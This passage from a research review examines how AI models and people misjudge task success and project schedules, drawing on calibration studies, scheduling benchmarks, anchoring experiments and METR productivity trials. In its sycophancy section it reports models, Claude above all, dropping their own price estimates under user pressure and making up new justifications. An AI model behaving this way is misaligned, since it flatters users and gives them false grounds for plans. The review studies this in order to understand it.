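| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to look for faults | 61% | 62% | 47% |

A forecaster who is too optimistic about everything can still be useful if the tasks that succeed get higher estimates than the tasks that fail. A common test is to pick one success and one failure at random and check whether the success had the higher estimate. With random guesses, it would 50% of the time. With estimates made before the work, it did 62% of the time for GPT, 53% for Gemini and 64% for Claude. With estimates made afterwards, the figures fell to 58%, 51% and 55%, even though the reviewer could see the finished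 code. There were only 22 to 35 successes per model, so the drop could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. On one task, the estimate before the work was 45%, because the agent would need to know an exact setting name that it had no way to look up. The reviewer saw a tidy solution and raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

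The estimates made during the work look more sensible, because they fall towards the actual success rate. But they fell on successful and failed runs alike. Claude's fell by 46 points on the runs that succeeded and by 38 on those that failed, so a manager who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have abandoned good ones at least as readily as bad ones. (The agents in Lin and colleagues' budget tests had the opposite fault, and stayed hopeful until late in a failing run.)

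The Brier score measures calibration and separation together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Every method in the study did worse, with best scores of 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Someone who took the simplest outside view, knowing each model's success rate and giving it for every task, would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 respectively, better than all the estimates that involved reading the task.

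### Telling the reviewer to look for faults

Kaddour and colleagues also prompted the reviewer to search for bugs before giving an estimate. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding reviewer gave it 25% after finding that a later step would drop the new information, and the fix did fail. Across all tasks, the fault-finding prompt lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and roughly doubled the cost per review.

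The prompt lowered the GPT reviewer's estimates by 11 points for changes that worked and by 12 points for those that didn't, so the reviewer was no better at telling the two apart. Its estimates had been 39 points too high on average, so almost any reduction would have made them look better.

Anyone with a record of past results can make that reduction without a second review. One standard method, Platt scaling, replaces each stated estimate s with

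corrected estimate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(A × s + B)))

where A and B are the values that best fit past outcomes. B moves all the estimates up or down, and A spreads them out or squeezes them together. Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration by grouping similar estimates and averaging the gap between the stated chance and the share of successes in each group. For GPT, the gap was 0.42 with the ordinary prompt, 0.30 with the fault-finding prompt and 0.01 after Platt scaling.

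A gap of 0.01 is easy to achieve, even with estimates that barely separate successes from failures. In that case, the best value of A is close to zero, and the formula gives nearly every task about a 35% chance of success. This would help someone budgeting for 100 tasks, who needs to know that about 65 will fail, but not someone deciding which of them to attempt. The correction also requires results from similar tasks, which the fault-finding prompt does not.

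The prompt may have helped the other two models more. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. For both models, the difference between failures and successes is too small to rule out chance, so the case for fault-finding as a planning step rests partly on other evidence.

Asking several models for a second opinion did not help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. They agreed because they all predicted success nearly every time.

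### Learning from failure

Overestimates matter most when a model acts on them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. It could see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had an even chance of being able to solve each one. On average, a model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing, and one that judged its own ability perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

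The models made roughly rational choices given the chances of success they stated. But those chances were too high, so the models earned less than they could have. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or choices over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made money. It got no better at telling which tasks it could do, so its profit came mainly from being more cautious.

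After failing about half the time, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. This resembles the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks took longer. Here the models could see their own record and still overestimated their chance of success. But that record contained at most eight results, which is little evidence compared with everything else a model has learned about programming. A careful forecaster might also have lowered its estimate only part of the way toward the observed success rate.

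Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 longer software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident, and more overconfident, as they worked. In Kaddour's study, a different Claude model grew less confident. This may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and prompted it to look for signs of confusion. If changing the prompt can reverse the trend, a change in confidence is a poor basis for deciding whether to continue.

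### Have newer models improved?

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their chances of success on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its chances by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

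The gap between predicted and actual success can shrink without a model getting better at judging its chances. GLM-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time on the easier set, so its average prediction could not have been more than 27 points too high. A model that always predicted 86% would be 51 points too high on tasks it solves 35% of the time, but only 13 points too high on tasks it solves 73% of the time. As models improve, part of their overconfidence will disappear just because they succeed more often, and it can return on harder tasks.

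Success on single tasks is also a poor guide to success on a plan with many steps. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten recent coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. The agents completed 95% of individual requests. If failures were independent, as with the twenty small risks described earlier, that rate would give a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. The agents completed 39% of the chains without a mistake. They finished 51% with working code, because some mistakes were repaired later in the chain.

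The same ten models then reviewed finished code, half of it wrong, and gave the right verdict 53% of the time. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. As with the fault-finding prompt, strictness mostly changed how much code the models accepted, not how well they told correct code from wrong code. The test was hard because agents had already submitted all of the wrong code as finished and had probably caught the obvious mistakes themselves.

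At least one recent model tends to underestimate its own performance. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to rebuild a program and then predict their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. On one large program, however, Sol and Opus 5 each predicted about 70% and scored below 15%.

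An agent's runs contain some information about its chance of success that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), a coding agent's stated confidence ranked a success above a failure 57% of the time, while a score calculated from the text it had produced did so 77% of the time. Training can also help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent in a simulated household for stating chances of success that matched the outcomes of its attempts, and its average calibration gap fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognising likely failures at the start matters more for planning, but nobody has shown that this ability carries over from household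 puzzles to projects.

### How often do ranges contain the truth?

Plans also need ranges, such as two figures that the planner is 90% confident a cost will fall between. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025, and let them search older articles. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used Fermi questions, which ask for rough magnitudes, such as the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. The table also includes Ouyang and colleagues' token forecasts, described earlier.

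| Quantity | Forecaster | Stated confidence | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in the news | 11 models | 90% | 61.5–79.1% |
| Agents' own token use, before starting | Several agents | 90% | 52.7% |
| Fermi questions | GPT-4o mini | 90% | 63% |
| Fermi questions | GPT-4o mini | 95% | 59% |
| Fermi questions | GPT-4o mini | 99% | 64% |

People do about as badly, judging by the review that Kahneman and Tversky cited.

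For a budget, the top of the range matters most. The top of a good 90% range is a P95, meaning the actual cost should exceed it only 5% of the time. GPT-5.4's 90% ranges contained the true value 75% of the time. If its misses were split evenly between too high and too low, the true value would exceed the top about 12% of the time, making the supposed P95 a P88. Projects run over budget more often than under, so their costs would probably exceed the top even more often.

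GPT-4o mini's coverage hardly changed when the prompt asked for more confidence. Epstein and colleagues propose that a model considers only part of the possibilities each time it answers, so no range it gives can cover more than that part. If that part held 65% of the probability, ranges at 90%, 95% and 99% would contain the truth 59%, 62% and 64% of the time, close to the figures in the table. A model that gave much the same range whatever confidence level the prompt requested would also produce similar figures. The newer models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at several levels did widen their ranges for higher confidence, but by too little, and the shortfall was largest at the highest levels.

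When the prompt asked for a range without naming a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%. The size of the answer mattered more. Most models' ranges covered over 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, where most project budgets lie.

Even wide ranges can miss the true value. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models predicted how well algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the measured uncertainty, yet the median model's ranges contained the true value only 13.9% of the time, compared with 36.5% for ranges drawn at random. The models' estimates were too far off for a modest safety margin to correct.

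Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction. They took questions with known answers, measured how far each answer fell outside the model's range, and widened all new ranges by a margin large enough to have covered the desired share of the old answers. This brought coverage close to the stated level. The method works only if the new questions resemble the old ones, and it widens every range by the same amount, regardless of how sure the model should have been.

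### Forecasting public events

Models look much better in forecasting tournaments. The forecasting site Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The four highest-placed individuals in the summer round were still human.

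The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from another set of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that conclusion. Good Judgment sells forecasts by skilled humans, so it has an interest in the answer. It has not found models equal to its forecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small.

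These results are compatible with the poor ranges above. A tie with professionals shows that the best bots are as good as skilled people, who are not perfectly calibrated either. The tie also required combining only the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. Someone who asks one model for one range should expect worse results.

The questions are also easier to forecast than the outcome of a plan. Metaculus asked in spring how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Each question had a fixed meaning and an answer within months. Tesla's earlier deliveries are public, so a forecaster can easily start from the outside view. A new hospital or software system often has no such record, and the people running the project can drop features until they can declare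 success. Good Judgment also objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, which limits what can be learned from them about forecasts over several years.

A tournament forecaster does not carry out the plan, either. It needs to know about Tesla to predict Tesla's deliveries, but an agent predicting its own success has to know which mistakes it will make and fail to notice. The Waterloo observers were less optimistic than the students doing the assignment, so a model might also judge another model's work less optimistically than its own. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own changes an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave GPT's changes 91% and its own 72%. All four estimates were too high, even those for the other model's work, perhaps because the reviewer was still reading one proposed solution closely and had no record of how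 often such solutions had worked.

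## Why would a model's schedule come out too short?

Models tend to overestimate how long small tasks take, whether a model or a person does the work. A schedule built from these estimates can still be too short, because its total also depends on how the tasks fit together and what the schedule leaves out.

### Adding up the steps

Suppose a project has twenty tasks that must be done one after another. Each has a median duration of 5 days, and the log of its duration has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.6, so about two-thirds of such tasks take between 2.7 and 9.1 days. A planner who adds the medians gets 100 days.

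As with the 100 tickets described earlier, that total is too low, because long tasks add more days than short ones save. For durations that follow a bell curve on a log scale:

average = median × e^(σ²/2) = 5 × e^0.18 ≈ 6 days

The expected total is therefore about 120 days. If the tasks are independent, those that run long and those that run short partly cancel out and the total stays fairly close to 120, so the chance of finishing within 100 days is only about one in eight. Adding up a perfect P50 estimate for each step thus gives roughly a P12 estimate for the whole plan.

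A planner who uses the most common duration for each task does worse. That duration is 5 × e^(−0.36), or about 3.5 days, so twenty tasks add up to 70 days. But a planner who overestimates every task by 20% gets the average total right by accident, so the models' tendency to overestimate small tasks may hide this error in some of their schedules.

Real tasks are rarely independent. A shortage of electricians or a new safety rule delays many of them at once. The table shows the results for the same twenty tasks when some of the variation comes from shared causes.

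| Variation from shared causes | Average total | Median total | Chance of finishing within 100 days | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 118 days | 12% | 143 days |
| Half | 120 days | 109 days | 42% | 190 days |
| All | 120 days | 100 days | 50% | 216 days |

Causes of delay that tasks share don't change the project's average duration, but they widen the range of likely durations. They make the 100-day target more likely to be met, since a project that avoids the shared problem runs fast throughout, but they also make long overruns more likely. A planner who assumes tasks are independent would give 143 days as the P90, the date with a 10% chance of being missed. If half of the variation is shared, that chance is about 27%.

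Tasks that run in parallel cause a different problem because the next stage has to wait for the slowest, as in the launch that needed five teams. If ten independent tasks are each 80% likely to be ready by the planned date, the chance that all ten are ready is only 11%. Ten parallel tasks with the 5-day median above typically take about 12 days to all finish, but a chart drawn from the medians shows 5. Shared causes of delay help here, because the delays tend to fall on the same projects. If half of the variation is shared, the chance that all ten are ready rises to about 38%.

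A model that lists a project's steps in a table and adds up their estimated durations will make these errors unless the estimates are high enough to compensate. An agent that can run code could avoid them by simulating the project a few thousand times. The scheduling tests described below don't measure how often models make these errors, because they check whether a schedule obeys the stated rules or matches an existing one, not whether it allows for delay.

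### Work that nobody listed

Omitted work can matter more than the arithmetic. Suppose someone has to approve each of the twenty tasks before the next can start. An approval takes half a day of the reviewer's time, but the reviewer has other things to do. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = (share of time busy ÷ share of time free) × average review time

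If a review takes half a day, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time keeps each task waiting for an average of 2 days (0.8 ÷ 0.2 × 0.5) before starting on it. At 90%, the average wait is 4.5 days. A plan that lists only the work would show half a day for the review in both cases, or might omit the review entirely.

The next table adds this and two other kinds of omitted work to the project, using the reviewer who is busy 80% of the time. The figures are invented but not extreme.

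| What the plan allows for | Average total |
|---|---|
| Median duration of each task | 100 days |
| Average duration of each task | 120 days |
| Half a day of review for each task, after a 2-day wait | 170 days |
| One task in five going back for 2 days of corrections and a second review | 188 days |
| One day's wait at each of the 19 handovers between people | 207 days |

Averages instead of medians add 20 days, and the unlisted work adds 87.

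Some evidence suggests that models plan from a list of the work itself. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to explain their time forecasts. The models listed the technical steps when forecasting their own work, but when forecasting a skilled professional's, they occasionally named the person who had first done the task, a crude outside view based on a single case. The step lists resemble the Waterloo students' thoughts, which were mostly about the work ahead. But most of the agents' time forecasts in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's main experiment were too long, so thinking in steps doesn't always produce a short estimate. The tasks also involved no colleagues or approvals, so the models had less to leave out.

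AI tools add a new kind of work that a plan can miss. In *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation* (2026), managers described planning for the effort of reviewing, validating and integrating what models produce. They also said they could see less of the work done through a model, which makes it harder to notice that a task has fallen behind. A model that learned about software projects mainly from text written before these tools existed might leave out the work of reviewing and integrating their output, though this is conjecture.

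Most scheduling benchmarks, like the ticket test, can't detect omitted tasks because they provide the list of tasks. A better test would be to give a model the description of a finished project, ask it for a full schedule, and count how many of the activities that took time appear in it.

### Can models build a workable schedule?

A schedule can also be too short because it is impossible to carry out. *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) tested this with a classic problem in which tasks depend on one another and compete for limited resources. One version involved moving a data centre. Jain and Wetter work for Labelbox, which supplies training data to AI developers.

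Jain and Wetter began with rules about order alone, such as "install the racks before the servers", and strong models made almost no mistakes even as the number of rules grew. They then added periods when equipment was out of service, windows in which a task had to happen, and pairs of tasks that could not run at the same time. When these rules interacted, the share of workable schedules fell sharply. Jain and Wetter conclude that the models struggled mainly with the interaction between kinds of rule, not with the length of the chain of tasks.

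Overlooking a rule tends to make a schedule shorter, because removing a rule can never lengthen the shortest possible schedule. If two 5-day jobs need the same crane, they take 10 days, but a planner who forgets about the crane can show both finishing in 5. A model can also make a schedule too long by leaving needless gaps. The models that Jain and Wetter tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may handle more rules at once. Ordinary scheduling software can also check a model's plan for conflicts, as long as someone has entered limits such as the shared crane.

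Other benchmarks are further from a real project. In *TCP* (2025), a model reads a conversation between people planning something together and must find a plan that fits the limits they mention, such as time zones and days when someone is away. The longest of these projects lasts seven days. According to *SCHEDBench* (2026), such tests mostly leave out the networks of dependent tasks and the competition for machines that make industrial scheduling hard. They can show whether a model can reason about dates, but the prompt gives the model everything it has to fit together, so a model could pass all of them and still produce a schedule for building a hospital that is three years too short.

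The scheduling system in *CONSTRUCTA* had a more realistic task, with 4,340 activities from the construction of semiconductor plants. The researchers hid parts of an expert-made schedule and asked the system to fill them in. The results for start and finish dates, which count the system's top two predictions, were:

| Information and training | Score for dates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with randomly chosen rows of the schedule | 8.4% |
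| With definitions and passages from construction manuals | 12.5% |
| With related activities from the same schedule | 25.9% |
| With training on expert preferences as well | 37.3% |

The largest gain came from showing the model the activities before, after and around the missing one. Those activities narrow down where the missing one can go, so the test is closer to filling a gap in a schedule than to writing a schedule.

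As with story points, the score measures agreement with experts' estimates rather than with how long the work took. If the experts allowed 10 weeks for a job that took 16, an answer of 16 would count as wrong.

### A deadline in the prompt

People often mention a date when they ask for a plan. That date may act as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it even when it carries no information.

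Anchoring has a large effect on human planners. In an experiment that Science Norway describes, programmers who had received a short suggested deadline estimated half as much time as a control group for the same job. The laboratory study *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation* found that the bias persisted even after people had estimated and carried out the task several times. A planner's own first estimate could have the same effect as a number from someone else. A model that opens its answer with "a 12-week plan" might then fit the steps to the 12 weeks, but this is conjecture.

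Models are prone to anchoring in general. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) had 20 models play a manager allocating from 0% to 100% of a resource, such as a marketing budget. Half of the prompts began with an extra question, such as whether the manager intended to allocate more than 87%. The number was random, but it moved nearly every model's answers. The average effect was about 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum.

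Anchors seem to influence a model more when it is less sure of its answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and were swayed when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. If this holds for durations, a deadline should most influence plans for unfamiliar projects, where the user most needs an independent estimate.

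More reasoning may do little to reduce anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning reduced anchoring more than any other remedy, though nothing eliminated it. But in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), longer reasoning made no difference to anchoring. Both findings could hold if some reasoning helps but further reasoning adds nothing. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the anchoring score on all five test questions, but only by 0.015 on average, and five questions are too few to rule out chance.

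No published experiment appears to have used a deadline as the anchor for a model's schedule, so the case for this cause rests on analogy. The analogy is imperfect because a deadline can help predict when work will finish. The Waterloo students finished the same computer assignment sooner when their deadline was earlier, so a model would have been right to predict this. A deadline should affect an estimate of the hours of work much less. A clean test would therefore ask models to estimate hours of work, vary only the deadline, and use tasks whose actual hours are known.

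A schedule may also end exactly on the deadline because the user asked for one that does. *Buying time in software development* (2021) describes the software researcher Magne Jørgensen's distinction between three numbers that companies often mix up: the effort that the estimator believes the project has a given chance of not exceeding, the effort written into the plan, and the effort that a client would accept. Someone who asks a model for "a plan to launch by March" has asked for the second or third number, and a model that provides it has followed the instruction. The reader would be mistaken to treat that plan as a forecast.

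### Agreeing with the user

A user's hopes can also affect the answer, because models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. Researchers call this sycophancy. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) measured it with prices in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*. They asked two small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to price a new T-shirt from a brief that included its costs and competitors. Without any suggestion, the median price was $65 for Claude and $58 for GPT.

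In one set of prompts, the brief included a price suggested by someone such as an intern, a manager or the consultancy McKinsey. In another, the model gave its own price first, and the user then asked whether it was sure and passed on someone's suggested price.

| Suggested price | Claude: average shift when the suggestion came first | Claude: adopted it exactly after one challenge | GPT: average shift when the suggestion came first | GPT: adopted it exactly after one challenge |
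|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, below the cost of making the shirt | −$0.91 | 0% | −$5.26 | 0% |
| About 55% below the model's own | −$4.35 | 83.5% | −$8.30 | 0% |
| About 20% below | −$5.38 | 99.6% | −$4.51 | 25.9% |
| About 20% above | +$6.41 | 97.5% | +$11.42 | 32.1% |
| About 55% above | +$5.40 | 63.6% | +$17.76 | 0.8% |

When the suggestion came first and was about 20% too low, both models moved roughly 45% of the way towards it. If they treated time the same way, a model that would otherwise forecast 100 days would forecast about 91 after reading that the sponsor hoped for 80. The challenge had a much stronger effect on Claude, which nearly always gave up its own number. GPT did so less often, but if the user kept pressing for up to five rounds, it adopted the 20%-lower price 69% of the time.

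Claude also changed its reasons. In one conversation, it recommended $48 as a competitive price for a high-quality basic shirt. After hearing that an intern preferred $160, it reclassified the shirt as a luxury product and recommended $160. Similarly, if a manager persuades a model to cut its estimate from nine months to six, the model may give a good explanation of why six months is realistic, but that explanation would not be evidence that the work can be done in that time.

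These results don't apply directly to schedules. A T-shirt has no single correct price, so deferring to a colleague about it is less clearly a mistake than deferring about how long concrete takes to set. Larger models may also be harder to sway. The influence worked in both directions, so agreeing with the user shortens a schedule only when the user wants a short one. Users probably usually do, because sponsors seldom ask for a later finish.

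Under repeated pressure, Claude eventually accepted a price of $160 in 83% of conversations but $10 in only 13%, even though the brief made both prices indefensible. Claude could reject $10 simply because it was below the $12 cost per shirt given in the brief, whereas rejecting $160 took a judgement about the market. A schedule usually has no such floor, so it might help if the user supplies one, such as the shortest time in which anyone has finished a similar project.

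### Training that rewards confident answers

After learning from text, most chat models go through preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. If these judges prefer "this will take 12 weeks" to "this could take anywhere from 10 to 30", training will favour single estimates and narrow ranges.

The idea that this makes schedules too short is conjecture. A preference for confidence alone would narrow the range of estimates without moving its middle. To shorten the estimate, judges would also have to prefer good news or mistake a short schedule for a competent plan. Both seem plausible, since judges can tell which of two plans reads better but not which would have finished on time. Researchers could test the idea by asking one model for the same forecasts before and after preference training, on tasks with known durations.

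The final stage of *CONSTRUCTA* shows how preference training can pass a planner's habits on to a model. The system learned to prefer examples that matched the experts' schedule over ones that didn't, and its agreement with the experts rose. The same training would have made it more accurate about construction if the preferred examples had come from site records.

### Plans and outcomes in the training text

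Organisations publish plans to win money or permission, but have less reason to publish a full account of how long each step took. If plans outnumber records of outcomes in the text that models learn from, a model might learn to write schedules as optimistic as the ones in those plans. Nobody outside the AI companies can easily check whether plans are more common, because the companies don't release most of their training data.

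A model's schedule may come out too short because the request resembles the opening of a document written before the work began, and a model trained to continue text will tend to write what such documents contain. It could answer correctly that kitchen renovations usually run late and still write a six-week schedule, because that length is common in renovation schedules. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test. A researcher could ask a model for a schedule, ask in a separate conversation how long similar projects had taken, and compare the two totals.

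*Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment, which tested ideals rather than plans. In three separate prompts, GPT-4 was asked for the average value of everyday quantities, the ideal value, and the first number that came to mind. For minutes late to an appointment, it gave an average of 14.4, an ideal of 0 and a first number of 3.1. In 24 of 36 categories, the first number was on the ideal side of the average. If GPT-4 chose durations the same way, its schedules would fall between how long tasks take and how long they ideally should take.

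This result is much weaker than it looks, because most of GPT-4's first numbers were close to 3 whatever the question, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. A model that answered 3 every time would have landed on the ideal side in 26 of the 36 categories, more than GPT-4 did.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers invented a hobby called glubbing and gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly hours, which averaged about 45. Some prompts described glubbing as healthy and gave better grades for more hours, and others did the reverse. GPT-4's first number shifted in the direction the prompt favoured, but it gave the average accurately when asked. The final version of the paper, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), reports similar shifts in areas such as public health and economic trends.

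Neither version tested schedules, GPT-4 is several generations old, and planning involves more than giving the first number that comes to mind. But the glubbing result suggests that the wording of a request matters, since the same model was biased when it picked a number freely and accurate when it had to report an average.

### What makes schedules too long?

Several influences can instead make a schedule too long. The best supported, described earlier, is that models use human durations for machine work. As Garikaparthi points out, a model can't tell its own speed from the prompt, and some providers now offer the same model at more than one speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that agents might also base their forecasts on typical running times learned from timestamps in their training data, or on an assumed writing speed, but their experiments could not distinguish between these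 explanations.

A late date in the prompt should lengthen a schedule for the same reason that an early one shortens it. Coarse units might also lengthen it. If a model plans in whole weeks and rounds up, twenty tasks of two working days each take 20 weeks instead of 8. More detail can lengthen an estimate too, as it did when Sol forecast how long rebuilding a program would take, possibly because each detail added another task.

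These influences should be strongest for short tasks that a machine does alone, which make up most of the tests so far. Such tasks rarely involve approvals, handovers or shared delays, but these accumulate in a project with many people. A model could therefore overestimate the time needed for every task in the tests and still underestimate the length of a two-year programme.

One schedule can contain both kinds of error. Suppose a model allows 10 days for programmers to write a feature, based on how long such work took before coding agents, and no time for checking the result. An agent writes the code in 2 days, and the team spends 9 days reviewing it, fixing it and fitting it into the product. The work takes 11 days, only one more than planned, but the plan is wrong about who will be busy. If twenty features go through the same two reviewers, the project's finish date will depend mainly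 on how long features wait for review.

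## What happens when people plan with an AI?

Anyone who plans with an AI has to forecast how much time the AI will save, which older projects never required. People tend to overestimate these savings. They may also adopt a model's optimistic estimates for the rest of the plan, though there is much less evidence for that.

### How much time will AI save?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects. The tasks averaged two hours each, and the programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Before each task, the programmer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the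 code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

The table shows what the forecasts and results imply for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts' forecast | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast before the work | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
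| Measured | 119 minutes |

A schedule based on the programmers' forecast would have allowed 76 minutes for work that took 119, an overrun of 57%. With so few programmers in the study, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown would have meant an overrun of 34%.

The programmers were otherwise reasonable estimators. Their forecasts correlated with actual times (0.64 with AI, 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their mistake about AI was optimism bias but not the planning fallacy, because they had no record that contradicted them. Each programmer did a given task only once, with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

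Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar error in tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. One group of volunteers predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them.

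| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| With AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |

Unlike the Waterloo students, people predicted their unaided times well, perhaps because the tasks were so short. With AI, they took twice as long as they had predicted. Writing the prompts took 49 seconds on average, longer than people had expected the whole task to take.

Using AI made the error worse. In a further experiment, some volunteers had to do two tasks with AI and others did them alone. Those who had used AI then chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and believed more strongly that it was faster. The error also seems specific to AI. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that people expected AI to save them 69 seconds per task, but a highly intelligent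 human helper to save only 17. People also reported less effort when they used AI, which fits the explanation that they confuse ease with speed.

### What have newer tools changed?

Newer tools probably save the programmers time instead of slowing them down, but how much time is uncertain. In a second trial, begun in August 2025, METR (2026) studied ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. Both results are consistent with no saving, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

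METR considers these figures too low because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. If a programmer submits four tasks and holds back a fifth of similar size, and AI saves 4% of the time on the first four but would save 50% on the fifth, the saving across all five is about 13%.

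One programmer avoided submitting tasks they estimated would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. If such estimates are right, the trial missed very large savings, but estimates of this kind were wrong in the first trial. Measuring time has also become harder, because programmers often work on something else while an agent runs.

Estimates of how much time AI saves can quickly become outdated when a newer model arrives. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent up to eight hours making a machine-learning program run faster. Those who worked with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This suggests that a team that based its schedules on the older model could now allow too much time, although the comparison doesn't show how much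 time either model saves over working without AI.

People estimate much larger speed-ups from AI than any METR has measured against unaided work. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). METR's own employees reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. The respondents may be right about the speed-up, since the tools have improved so much. But METR knew of only one study that had compared programmers' beliefs with measured times for the same people, which was the first trial. METR's later check of seven employees' work relied on estimated times.

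Overestimating how much AI speeds up work can cause a large overrun even when AI helps. Suppose a job would take 90 days without AI. A manager who expects a threefold speed-up schedules 30 days. If the work goes only twice as fast, it takes 45 days, an overrun of 50%.

Faster coding doesn't necessarily speed up the whole project. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times or not at all. Coding agents increased the amount of code written by 30%. Finished tasks and projects rose by a small amount that chance could explain, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. A firm that looked only at the extra code might expect to clear a 100-day backlog in 77 days, but even with a 12% rise in finished work, it would take 89.

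### Does a model's advice make people more optimistic?

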